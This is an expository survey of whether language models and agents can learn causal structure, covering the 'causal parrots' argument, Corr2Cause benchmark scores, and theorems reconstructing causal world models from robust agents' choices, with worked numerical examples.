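### The argument from a single distribution

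The argument that training data can never settle certain causal questions has two premises:

1. Training fits the model to one probability distribution, that of its data.
2. That distribution is compatible with several causal graphs.

Where those graphs disagree, the data don't determine the answer, so a model that gives one can be right only by luck or by using other information.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a strong statement of this view by Pearl. He argued that a system that makes no reference to "the world outside the data" can only answer questions about seeing, however sophisticated its training objective.

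In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) give the fullest statement of the argument for language models, which they say "cannot be causal". They start from the causal hierarchy theorem, which seems to imply that no amount of data or computing power would let a model infer causes. But they then describe what they call a loophole, which is that the theorem allows causal conclusions if one adds causal assumptions, and a text can contain those assumptions. For example, someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains or by reading an encyclopedia.

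To make this precise, they call one structural causal model *meta* to another if observations in the first answer questions about interventions in the second. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which they attribute to national wealth. Suppose three fair coins decide whether a country is rich, whether it likes chocolate and whether it values science. Chocolate consumption is high if the country is rich and likes chocolate, and laureates are numerous if it is rich and values science. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. If every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would stay at a quarter. Data on chocolate and laureates alone can't show this, because they fit the graph "chocolate → laureates" equally well, and under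 that graph the share would rise to a half. But anyone who reads that chocolate has no effect on laureates can give the right answer.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only in this second way, by reciting causal knowledge as a parrot would. On their account, which they call the "correlation of causal facts", a model answers correctly only if the fact appeared in its training text and giving that fact minimises the training error.

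Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta models behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that language models give those answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps close to infeasible and test only the last. Not all of their results can be explained by simple recitation. In one test, they told models that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. Some questions used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered all 15 questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples. It couldn't have learned what a quab causes from its training text, so it had to combine the links in the question, although Zečević and colleagues point out that the worked examples showed it how.

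The claim that language models cannot be causal also depends on what "causal" means. Zečević and colleagues call a model causal with respect to a question if it gives the correct interventional answer, whatever the source of that answer. By that definition, a model that recites the effect of altitude on temperature is causal for that question. Their broader claim must therefore be about questions whose answers nobody has written down. Willig, Zečević and colleagues had earlier asked how far knowing causality differs from understanding it, in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), and left the question open.

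### What text adds to measurements

The first premise is correct for a model trained only to predict text, but the distribution is over sequences of words, not over altitudes and temperatures. This makes the second premise doubtful, because people may write different things under two causal graphs that produce the same measurements.

In the five-variable example, A — B → D ← C with D → E, observational measurements cannot determine the direction of the line between A and B. If researchers randomised A and published the results, they would report that B changed if A causes B, and that it didn't if B causes A. The published text would therefore differ between the two graphs, even though the observational measurements would be the same.

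A reader still needs an assumption about how accurate the reports are to draw conclusions about the world from them. Suppose 80 per cent of the reports state that B changed. We would expect this if A causes B and 80 per cent of reports are right, or if B causes A and 80 per cent are wrong. Collecting more reports of the same kind won't distinguish these cases. A reader who assumes that most reports are right can conclude that A causes B, but that assumption comes from outside the text, just as faithfulness comes from outside a table of measurements. The assumption can be false, since people repeat causal myths as well as findings. Zečević and colleagues suggest that this is why language models are sometimes right about causes and sometimes wrong.

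Pearl appears to have moved towards this view. In 2018 he held that machine learning could so far answer only questions about seeing. His co-author Mackenzie (2023) recalls this in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview about ChatGPT and GPT-4. The LessWrong post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* describes Pearl's answers in that interview as a partial retraction. A commenter on the post takes him to mean that some of the text a model conditions on plays the role of do(X). This would fit his framework, because a sentence about what happened when somebody set X is evidence about doing, even if whoever reads it has set nothing.

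Even if the text contains a causal fact, a model may not retrieve it reliably. Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and wrote each as a sentence, along with a copy that reversed cause and effect. They used an OpenAI model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To decide whether one variable causes another, they looked up the stored sentence closest in meaning to their query. When they asked about the effect of driving style on remaining fuel, four of five wordings gave the right answer. The wording with the verb "cause" matched a reversed sentence, in which a lack of fuel causes driving. The lookup found the right pair of concepts but not the right direction. A plain line in an essential graph also connects two variables without showing which causes the other.

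### Learning from other people's experiments

Data are passive if the learner did nothing to produce them, but Lampinen and colleagues stress that passive data need not be observational. Experimental results are still interventional data when the learner only reads about them.

Lampinen and colleagues tested what a passive learner can gain from such data. Each episode used a new causal graph on five variables, A to E. An expert program first intervened on each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the intervention that would most raise a specified variable. The researchers trained an agent only to imitate recordings of this expert. In all the training graphs, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. They then let the agent act for itself in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to raise E.

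The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In another experiment with ten variables, the agent received a cue about which five mattered. It intervened on exactly those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in training.

The agent could not have learned from the recordings that D affects E, because D never affected E in training. It learned from them how to experiment, and then discovered the effect through its own experiments in the new graph. In a follow-up test, agents that could only observe the new graph failed. The limit on observational data therefore still applies, but a system that can act after training doesn't have to rely on its training data to answer the question.

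Verbal explanations can also settle what the rest of the data leave open. In another task, the agent had to pick up an object that was unique in some respect. During training, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, and others explanations about a different feature. In a test where each object was unique in just one way, the agents chose according to the feature in their explanations. The explanations played the same role as background knowledge in an essential graph.

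Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could do something similar. It received four worked examples of a verbal version of the task, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. It then managed a new case in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. These results come from small, artificial systems with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues chose the examples in the prompt to get the best performance on the two familiar features.

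A record of someone's action isn't always as informative as an experiment. In the clinic from Park and Lee, physicians chose every treatment, but the records were misleading because age affected both the physician's choice and the patient's recovery. A recorded action can be treated like an experiment if whatever prompted it has no other influence on the outcome, or if the record includes what prompted it. The expert program met this condition because it worked through the variables in order from a random starting point. Reports of randomised trials also meet it, but a post by someone who took a pill when they were already getting better does not.

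Many language models also learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a reward and adjusts. Its choice of output depends only on its input and on random sampling, so once we take the input into account, no hidden variable can affect both the choice and the result. If such a system assigned treatments at random in the clinic, it would find that A is the better treatment, the opposite of the ranking in the records. A model that can run a program can also experiment by changing one line, running the program again and checking whether the error disappears. But a system can experiment only on what it can set, so a model that learns which replies people prefer has tested the effects of its replies but not the effects of interest rates or drugs.

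### Variation without an experiment

In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Pietsch (2026) argues that even ordinary text supports a kind of experimental reasoning, because the same words appear in so many contexts. He starts from the method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance and the outcome differs too, that circumstance makes a difference to the outcome.

In one of his examples, a model has to predict the last word of sentences about translation. The English "dog" becomes "Hund" in German and "chien" in French, while "cat" becomes "Katze" in German. A model that ignores either the animal or the language will get at least one of these wrong. A model that gives weight to whether the sentence has "word" or "token" before "dog" will also make mistakes, because that choice doesn't affect the translation. Training to reduce prediction errors therefore favours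 models that pick out the words that do affect it.

Pietsch says this reasoning requires homogeneity, meaning that the cases compared must not differ in any other relevant way. For text, the preceding words must contain everything relevant to the next one, at least well enough to fix its probability. Like causal sufficiency, this condition can fail if something unrecorded affects both the earlier words and the later ones. The text must also vary enough. If it contained only "the English word 'dog'" with its German translation and "the English token 'cat'" with its French one, three things would change at once, and a model couldn't learn which of them mattered.

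A larger difficulty is that we can't determine causal direction from the fact that a variable makes a difference to a prediction. In Pietsch's example, rain makes a street wet, and people wear raincoats on most wet days. A model that predicts wet streets does best if it relies on rain and ignores raincoats. But if the street is wet whenever it rains and at no other time, wet streets predict rain just as well as rain predicts wet streets. The same was true of the two variables in the coin example.

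Differences between contexts can reveal the causal direction if only one of the mechanisms changes. Suppose that in two cities, rain always wets the streets, and cleaning wets them on a tenth of the days without rain.

| | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with rain | 10% | 50% |
| Rainy days with wet streets | 100% | 100% |
| Dry days with wet streets | 10% | 10% |
| Wet-street days with rain | 53% | 91% |

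We can treat the city as an extra variable, like the variable T that stood for an imprecise intervention. City and wetness are dependent but become independent once we know whether it rained. If neither rain nor wetness affects which city a record comes from, and there are no hidden common causes, Meek's first rule gives city → rain → wetness. Text from many places and periods may therefore contain natural experiments. To use them, a model has to match each statement to the context it describes, and the contexts must not differ in every mechanism at once.

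### Why a causal answer can be wrong

A wrong answer from a language model doesn't by itself show that its training data were inadequate. The mistake has at least three possible causes, each with a different remedy.

| Problem | Example from the five-variable graph | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The members of the class disagree | Does A cause B? | An experiment or background knowledge |
| The data settle the claim, but the model doesn't deduce it | Does D cause E? | Better reasoning, or a program that applies the rules |
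| Two classes predict nearly the same statistics | Is the correlation between A and C zero, or 0.01? | More records |

The standard test of deduction is Corr2Cause, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*. They generated DAGs with two to six variables, grouped them into Markov equivalence classes, and described the independences of each class in plain English. Each item adds a hypothesis, such as "A directly causes B", which counts as valid only if it is true in every DAG in the class. The text specifies a closed system, which rules out hidden causes, so a program that builds the essential graph and checks each DAG in the class could answer every item correctly.

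Jin and colleagues tested 17 models and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of hypotheses a model labels valid that are valid) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses it labels valid). Random guessing scored 20.4 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. The best of the 17, a much smaller model called BART, scored only 33.4. Training on more than 200,000 examples raised one model to 94.7, but it had learned the style of the questions better than the reasoning behind them, so its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the hypotheses and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables.

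Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. In July 2025, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar reported scores for two of them in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*. They tried a single prompt that described the whole procedure for building an essential graph and checking the hypothesis. They also tried splitting the procedure into four prompts, one each for the skeleton, the v-structures, the arrows from Meek's rules and the final check.

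| Model | F1 with one prompt | F1 with four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

With four prompts, both models recovered every skeleton and almost all the v-structures. Most of the remaining errors came in the last two stages, applying Meek's rules and deciding whether a hypothesis held in every member of the equivalence class. Since GPT-4 was given the same independences in 2023, the low scores that year reflected weak deduction, not a limit on what the data could determine.

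Corr2Cause can't show whether a model can identify an open question, because its "invalid" label covers two different cases. For the five-variable graph, "A directly causes B" is invalid because it is true in only one of the two equivalent graphs, while "E directly causes D" is invalid because it is false in both. A model that wrongly inferred that B causes A would still label the first hypothesis correctly.

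### Near misses

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that the usual ways of training and prompting language models face a mathematical obstacle. They focus on near misses, which are graphs from different equivalence classes that produce almost the same statistics.

Their theorem covers models that score a premise x together with an answer y by taking a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If the features of the correct and the incorrect answer are nearly the same, their scores must be close too:

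$$|s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)|\le B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

Here B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how far the two feature vectors differ in direction. Because δ ignores length, the bound is guaranteed only if the two vectors are equally long. Otherwise the scores can differ even when δ is zero, and Roy and Parbhoo overlook this in their proof. If the lengths are equal and Bκ is 10, the scores can differ by at most 1.41 when δ is 0.01, and by at most 0.14 when δ is 0.0001. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² as the number of variables d grows, because the premise gets longer while the two answers still differ by only a few tokens. The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

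Even where the bound holds, it supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. It assumes that the features stay almost fixed during training (the lazy regime), and Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover networks that learn new features. A model's answer can also still be correct when the gap is small, since the correct answer only has to score higher.

The theorem also compares two answers to the same premise, whereas near-miss graphs produce two different premises. The same bound would apply to any yes-or-no question at the end of a long document, whether or not it concerned causes. Roy and Parbhoo's main example, a chain and a fork, is not a near miss. They state that the two graphs are not Markov equivalent, but the graphs are equivalent, so no independence could distinguish them, however well a model read the premise.

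The earlier pair, a chain X → Y → Z with weak links and the collider X → Y ← Z, are not Markov equivalent, but telling them apart from numerical data can take tens of thousands of records. In Corr2Cause, whether X and Z are independent is given in the text, so a careful reader needs no more data.

Roy and Parbhoo propose asking a language model smaller questions, such as whether one variable would change if somebody set another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probabilities of the candidate graphs. On Corr2Cause, this raised the F1 of one model, GLM-5.1, from 34.2 to 93.2. The starting score is far below those of the 2025 reasoning models, but the two studies used different prompts and report test sets of different sizes. Roy and Parbhoo also built a test with up to 24 variables, on which their method beat specially trained models. But every hypothesis in that test is invalid,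 so a program that always answered "invalid" would get a perfect score.

Asking these smaller questions is not an experiment, because nobody sets any variable. The convergence proof assumes that the model answers them correctly more than half the time. This assumption may be reasonable when the premise implies the answer, or when the model's training data describe a relevant experiment. But if the model's only information is that X and Y always agree, it has no basis for predicting what happens to Y when somebody sets X. Asking it repeatedly would raise the program's confidence without adding evidence.

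### What reports of experiments can settle

Suppose a model's training text includes reports of many large randomised trials of a drug. In these trials, 60 per cent of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 40 per cent of those who received a placebo. If the reports are accurate, the text establishes that the drug raises the recovery rate among patients like these by 20 percentage points.

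The same reports can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered did so because of it. If the drug harms nobody, 40 per cent of patients would recover with or without it and another 20 per cent only with it, so the chance that it caused her recovery is one in three. But if 60 per cent of patients would recover only with the drug and the other 40 per cent only without it, then it certainly caused her recovery. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, and more trials of the same kind would only measure the two recovery rates more precisely.

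## What an agent's choices under changed conditions reveal about its model of the world

A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment can't rely on the correlations that held on the old ward. To make good decisions there, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use this example to illustrate a theorem that we can reconstruct the causal graph of an agent's environment from its choices if the agent chooses well under a wide enough range of such changes. So if an agent's information leaves open the direction of a relevant arrow in that graph, the agent can't be sure of choosing well under all these changes.

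### The theorem

The environment consists of variables that each take finitely many values. It includes all their common causes, some of which the agent may never observe. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision given what the agent observes.

Richens and Everitt treat an agent as something that produces a policy for each change to the environment. For example, the AI in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) answers questions about the weather from a report of several measurements. If the wind reading stops tracking the wind, a capable agent stops repeating it and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Three definitions make the idea precise:

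- A *local intervention* changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as "set it to 1", "add 2" or "swap 0 and 1".
- A *mixture* carries out one of several local interventions at random, with chosen probabilities.
- *Regret* is the expected utility the agent loses by not following the best policy for the changed environment.

The rules have to ignore other variables because a rule such as "make Y depend on X" would create a loop if Y causes X, and we don't yet know the graph.

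The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. This holds for forecasting or image classification, but not for driving a car. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment's variables. If carrying an umbrella were best in all weather, we could learn nothing about an agent's knowledge of rain from its decision to carry one.

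For almost all decision tasks that meet these assumptions, the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph over the variables that affect the utility, and the probabilities of those variables. This includes variables that affect the utility only through what the agent observes. We need to know the list of variables and the utility function, but we only have to observe the decision. The exceptions have probability zero, like the exact cancellations that violate faithfulness. For example, the agent's choices will not reveal that X affects Y if X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and only the average matters to the decision. The result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the policies are responses to interventions.

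### How a switch in the choice reveals a probability

This example uses numbers from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). An agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1 without observing anything. It gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. We want to find the probability that Y is 0 when somebody sets X to 0. The true value is 0.7. The agent acts on this value, but we do not know it.

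1. We tell the agent that X will be set to 0, and it guesses that Y is 0.
2. We look for an intervention that makes the other guess better. Setting Y to 1 will do.
3. We offer the agent a mixture that sets X to 0 with probability q and sets Y to 1 otherwise. A guess of 0 is now correct with probability 0.7q, and a guess of 1 with probability 1 − 0.7q.
4. We raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the agent's guess switches from 1 to 0. This happens at q = 5/7, where the two guesses are equally good.
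5. If p is the probability we want, the two guesses are equally good when pq = 1 − pq. Therefore p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

We then repeat the procedure with X set to 1. The agent now guesses that Y is 1, so the other intervention in the mixture has to set Y to 0. The agent switches its guess at q = 5/9, which means that Y is 0 with probability 0.1. Changing X from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that Y is 0 from 0.7 to 0.1, so X causes Y.

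We need the mixtures because we learn only which value of Y is more likely from the agent's choice under a single intervention. Since we know q, we can use it to measure how much more likely that value is.

In a larger graph, the method works backwards from the utility. Suppose the graph is A — B → D ← C with D → E, each variable has two values, and the agent has to guess E. We learn the probability of E given D by setting D. We can then learn the probability of D given B and C by setting those two, since it is the only unknown left in the equation. Setting A while holding C fixed then shows whether B depends on A. The agent's choices therefore determine the direction of the line between A and B, which observational data could not. If B does not depend on A, then A has no effect on E, and we learn nothing more about A from the agent's guesses.

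### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents aren't optimal, but Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it. In the guessing example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so our estimate of the probability would lie between 0.67 and 0.74. If setting X to 1 had changed that probability to 0.69 instead of 0.1, we couldn't tell whether X had any effect. The method includes only confirmed arrows, so the reconstructed graph may lack weak arrows but contains no false ones.

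Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had two hidden variables, X and Y, joined by an arrow in one direction or the other, and an agent that chose between two decisions. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions in the unchanged environment. The method still found the right graph about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

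The agent in this test was a program, not a trained network. It calculated the best decision from the true probabilities and chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The test therefore shows that the reconstruction tolerates fairly large mistakes, at least when there are only two candidate graphs, but it doesn't show that training produces agents that meet the theorem's conditions.

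The converse of the theorem is also true, and was largely known before. Anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best policy for every change of this kind, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

### When the training data leave the direction open

If a training method guaranteed that an agent would have low regret under every mixture of local interventions, we could reconstruct the causal graph from the agent's choices under those interventions. The training data and any assumptions built into the method must therefore already determine the graph. If they don't, no method can give this guarantee, although an agent might still choose well by luck.

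Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a label Y from features X, where Y causes X. To add numbers, suppose that a quarter of patients have a disease, a fifth have a fever, and three quarters of those with a fever have the disease. A classifier trained on unlimited patient records learns these proportions exactly, but they fit "disease → fever" and "fever → disease" equally well. Now suppose a drug gives every patient a fever and does nothing else.

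| | If disease causes fever | If fever causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease | 25% | 75% |
| Best diagnosis | no disease | disease |
| Accuracy of the best diagnosis | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the other diagnosis | 25% | 25% |

Whichever diagnosis the classifier gives, its regret is 0.5 under one of the two graphs. Choosing the diagnosis by coin toss gives an accuracy of 50 per cent and a regret of 0.25 under both graphs, and no method can guarantee a regret below 0.25.

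Data from a new setting can help reveal the causal direction even without labels. Suppose researchers have temperature records, but no diagnoses, from a ward where a treatment has cured everybody of the disease. If the disease causes fever, the share of patients with a fever will have fallen from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, the share among healthy patients in the original records. If fever causes the disease, the share will still be 20 per cent. Once the researchers know the direction, they can work out the best diagnosis for patients who have taken the fever-inducing drug.

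This works only if the researchers know that the treatment acted on the disease alone. It also matters which variable changed. Temperature records from the patients who took the fever-inducing drug would not show which way the arrow points, because everyone would have a fever in either case.

An agent that faces fewer kinds of change needs less information. In the five-variable example, given the usual assumptions, an agent that must guess E without observing anything can use observational data alone to prepare for changes to B, C or D, but not for changes to A.

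### Watching an agent in one setting

The theorem requires us to know the agent's policy under many changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour in one setting. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that setting.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is linked to the outcome, and unobserved factors affect both. They construct two models that give the same joint probabilities of blood pressure and outcome for each treatment. But the models predict different results if patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the higher of its two values.

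| Probability of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the original setting, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI that uses the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, while one that uses the second will choose treatment 0. An observer who has seen the AI only in the original setting can't predict which it will choose, even with unlimited records. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which the observer can at least rule out a decision. The condition is easier to meet if the value set by the intervention was already common in the original setting, because the records then contain more information about what happens at that value.

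### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent's goal instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can reach any state from any other and fully observes the current state. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

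We can estimate such a probability by giving the agent an either-or goal. Before trying an action 100 times in a certain state, the agent must use its first move to bet on whether a particular next state will follow at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3, the best agent bets on "more than k" for k up to 29 and on "at most k" from 30 onwards, so we can vary k and estimate the probability from where the agent switches.

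For a deterministic agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a probability P is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If P and δ are both one half, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 101 and at most 0.01 when n is 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about its environment if it can handle goals with enough steps.

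Richens and colleagues also tested agents trained on records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy placing any limits on the probabilities. For example, if all the actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The guessing agent from earlier also makes a single decision, but in that case we can vary q to measure how much more likely one outcome is than another.

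*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The proof doesn't work at one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between a goal's two alternatives always achieves at least half the highest possible success rate. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for deterministic agents, and allows for agents that can't fully observe the state.

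Oddly, this last extension implies that even an agent that sees nothing can "know" its environment. The goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent can pursue them by moving at random. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely to come true. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing the environment's probabilities.

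A world model in this sense can also leave causal questions open. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, recorded at the same moment. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of values is after each action. As Richens and colleagues note, those probabilities generally don't determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X. An agent therefore doesn't need to know the direction to pursue every goal in an unchanged environment, but it does need to know it to cope with interventions on X and Y.

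### What "learned" means

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent "must have learned a causal model" of its environment. Their proof shows that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to such a model, so anyone who has the policy can calculate the model from it.

Being able to infer a causal model from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent uses one to make them. A printed table could list the best guess in the earlier example for each setting of X and for every value of q in steps of 0.001. From the table we could calculate the probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 almost exactly and infer that X causes Y, yet the table performs no causal reasoning. Similarly, a network could produce the right choices in many ways, so its choices alone don't show how it computes them.

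The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the phrase "world model" because it reads the phrase as a claim about internal structure. It compares the theorem with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory. If someone's bets satisfy certain axioms, we can construct a utility function that fits them, but the person need not have any such function in mind. Richens and colleagues accept this limit on their 2025 result. They say it shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

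The theorems go further than the comparison with betting suggests, because a utility function constructed from bets describes only the bettor, while the model reconstructed from a robust agent's choices must match the actual environment. The agent's information about the environment could come from the training data, from assumptions built into the learning method, or from the designer, so the proof doesn't show that the agent learned it.

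Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same method recovers that model, even when the model doesn't match the environment.

### How realistic the required changes are

The 2024 theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most robots and many software agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). The shorter paper with the guessing example describes an early version of their algorithm, which requires optimal policies and some prior knowledge of how the decision connects to other variables, and doesn't recover the probabilities of variables that the decision affects directly.

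The requirement on the range of changes is harder to relax. The agent must choose well under interventions on every relevant variable, including those it never observes, and under every mixture of these interventions. Reconstructing the model also takes many queries. With 20 two-valued variables, the proof's method examines a direct cause of the utility under each of the 524,288 possible settings of the other 19, and each setting has its own switching point.

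The Alignment Forum post also objects that the theorem's agent receives a description of each intervention, whereas real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt argue that knowing the change only makes the task easier, since an agent that does well without a description could ignore one. The argument is valid, but few agents would do well without a description. In the guessing example, the agent observes nothing, so without a description it would have to give the same guess under every change, and no single guess is always best. The proof often puts the agent in this position by hiding its observations.

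Agents can sometimes work out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks the current state and how likely each possible change is, and updates both as it observes more. But this planner is given a causal model at the start.

An agent might also experiment in each new setting, as the agents trained by Lampinen and colleagues do, and so eventually achieve low regret even if it had no causal model beforehand. To infer what an agent already knew, we have to look at the choices it made before it could experiment.

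Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that performs well under a smaller set of changes has still learned part of the causal model. In the five-variable example, an agent that predicts E well whenever someone sets D must have information about how E depends on D. Its predictions don't show whether it has learned that B and C cause D.

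## Same outputs, different internal structure

We can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from a robust agent's choices, but a printed table could make the same choices. Markov equivalence seems to explain why behaviour tells us so little about a system's internal structure. The argument has three premises:

1. A trained network is a causal system, in which the inputs affect internal variables and these affect the outputs.
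2. Observational data cannot distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs.
3. Records of a network's inputs and outputs are observational data.

If all three are true, such records can't show which of several equivalent graphs describes the network. But the third premise is false whenever testers choose the inputs, because typing a prompt sets a variable. Markov equivalence also compares graphs over the same measured variables. A tester who sees only an input X and an output Y already knows that X affects Y and not the other way round, but doesn't know how the unmeasured variables in between work.

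The conclusion can still be true for a different reason, because many internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Two systems are input–output equivalent if they give the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, for every input. Input–output equivalence neither implies Markov equivalence nor follows from it. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, but we can tell them apart by setting X, as in the coin example. Systems can also be input–output equivalent without being Markov equivalent, as a later example with noisy links shows.

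### Prompts as interventions

For a language model, observing a prompt and setting it give the same information about the output. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a model as a collection of probability distributions over outputs, one for each prompt. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the other settings stay fixed. The prompt has no parents in this causal model, so an intervention on it has no arrows to erase:

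$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x).$$

Beckers therefore skips the separate step of calculating interventional distributions, as long as nobody intervenes on the model's inner workings.

The equation also often holds for records of ordinary use, because people's reasons for writing a prompt usually affect the reply only through the prompt. As in the clinic example, it can fail if an unrecorded cause affects both the prompt and the reply. This could happen if paying customers get a larger model and also ask harder questions.

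Even a complete list of output distributions doesn't settle what a model would have answered in a particular case. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time to each of two prompts, A and B. It has just received A and answered "yes". Two programs could produce this behaviour by drawing a random number between 0 and 1:

| | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| First program | "yes" if the number is below 0.5 | "yes" if the number is below 0.5 |
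| Second program | "yes" if the number is below 0.5 | "yes" if the number is 0.5 or more |

If the prompt had been B and the random number the same, the first program would have output "yes" and the second "no". Beckers prefers to treat the choice of each token as truly random, with no hidden number determining it. Running the model on B is then enough to find out what it might have output, which is "yes" half the time. Earlier methods that keep the sampling noise fixed require access to the sampler, which is not available for the most popular commercial models.

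### Three systems with the same error rate

Suppose a system receives one bit, X, and passes it along a series of links to the output, Y. Each link flips the bit with probability 0.1. In one system the bit travels X → M₁ → M₂ → Y, and in another it travels X → M₂ → M₁ → Y. The output is wrong if one link flips the bit or all three do:

$$3(0.1)(0.9)^2+(0.1)^3=0.244.$$

A system with a single link from X to Y that flips the bit with probability 0.244 has the same error rate. All three systems give the same distribution of outputs for each input, so they are input–output equivalent.

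If we define a link's fidelity as one minus twice its flip rate, a chain's fidelity is the product of its links' fidelities. Each link in the three-link chain here has a fidelity of 0.8, so the chain's fidelity is 0.8³ = 0.512, the same as the single link's. We can infer only this product from the inputs and outputs, not the number of links or their individual flip rates.

The two longer systems are not Markov equivalent, because their skeletons differ. X is adjacent to M₁ in one and to M₂ in the other. The single-link system doesn't contain M₁ or M₂, so Markov equivalence between it and the others is undefined.

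Recording M₁ and M₂ lets the tester tell the two longer systems apart. If the true order is X → M₁ → M₂ → Y, the independences give the essential graph X — M₁ — M₂ — Y. The tester knows that X comes first, so Meek's first rule directs every line. In this system, M₁ matches X in 90 per cent of runs and M₂ matches it in 82 per cent; in the other system, the figures are swapped. M₁ and M₂ differ in one run out of ten, and when they do, the earlier variable matches X nine times out of ten. A few dozen recorded runs will therefore usually settle the order, which no number of input–output tests could do.

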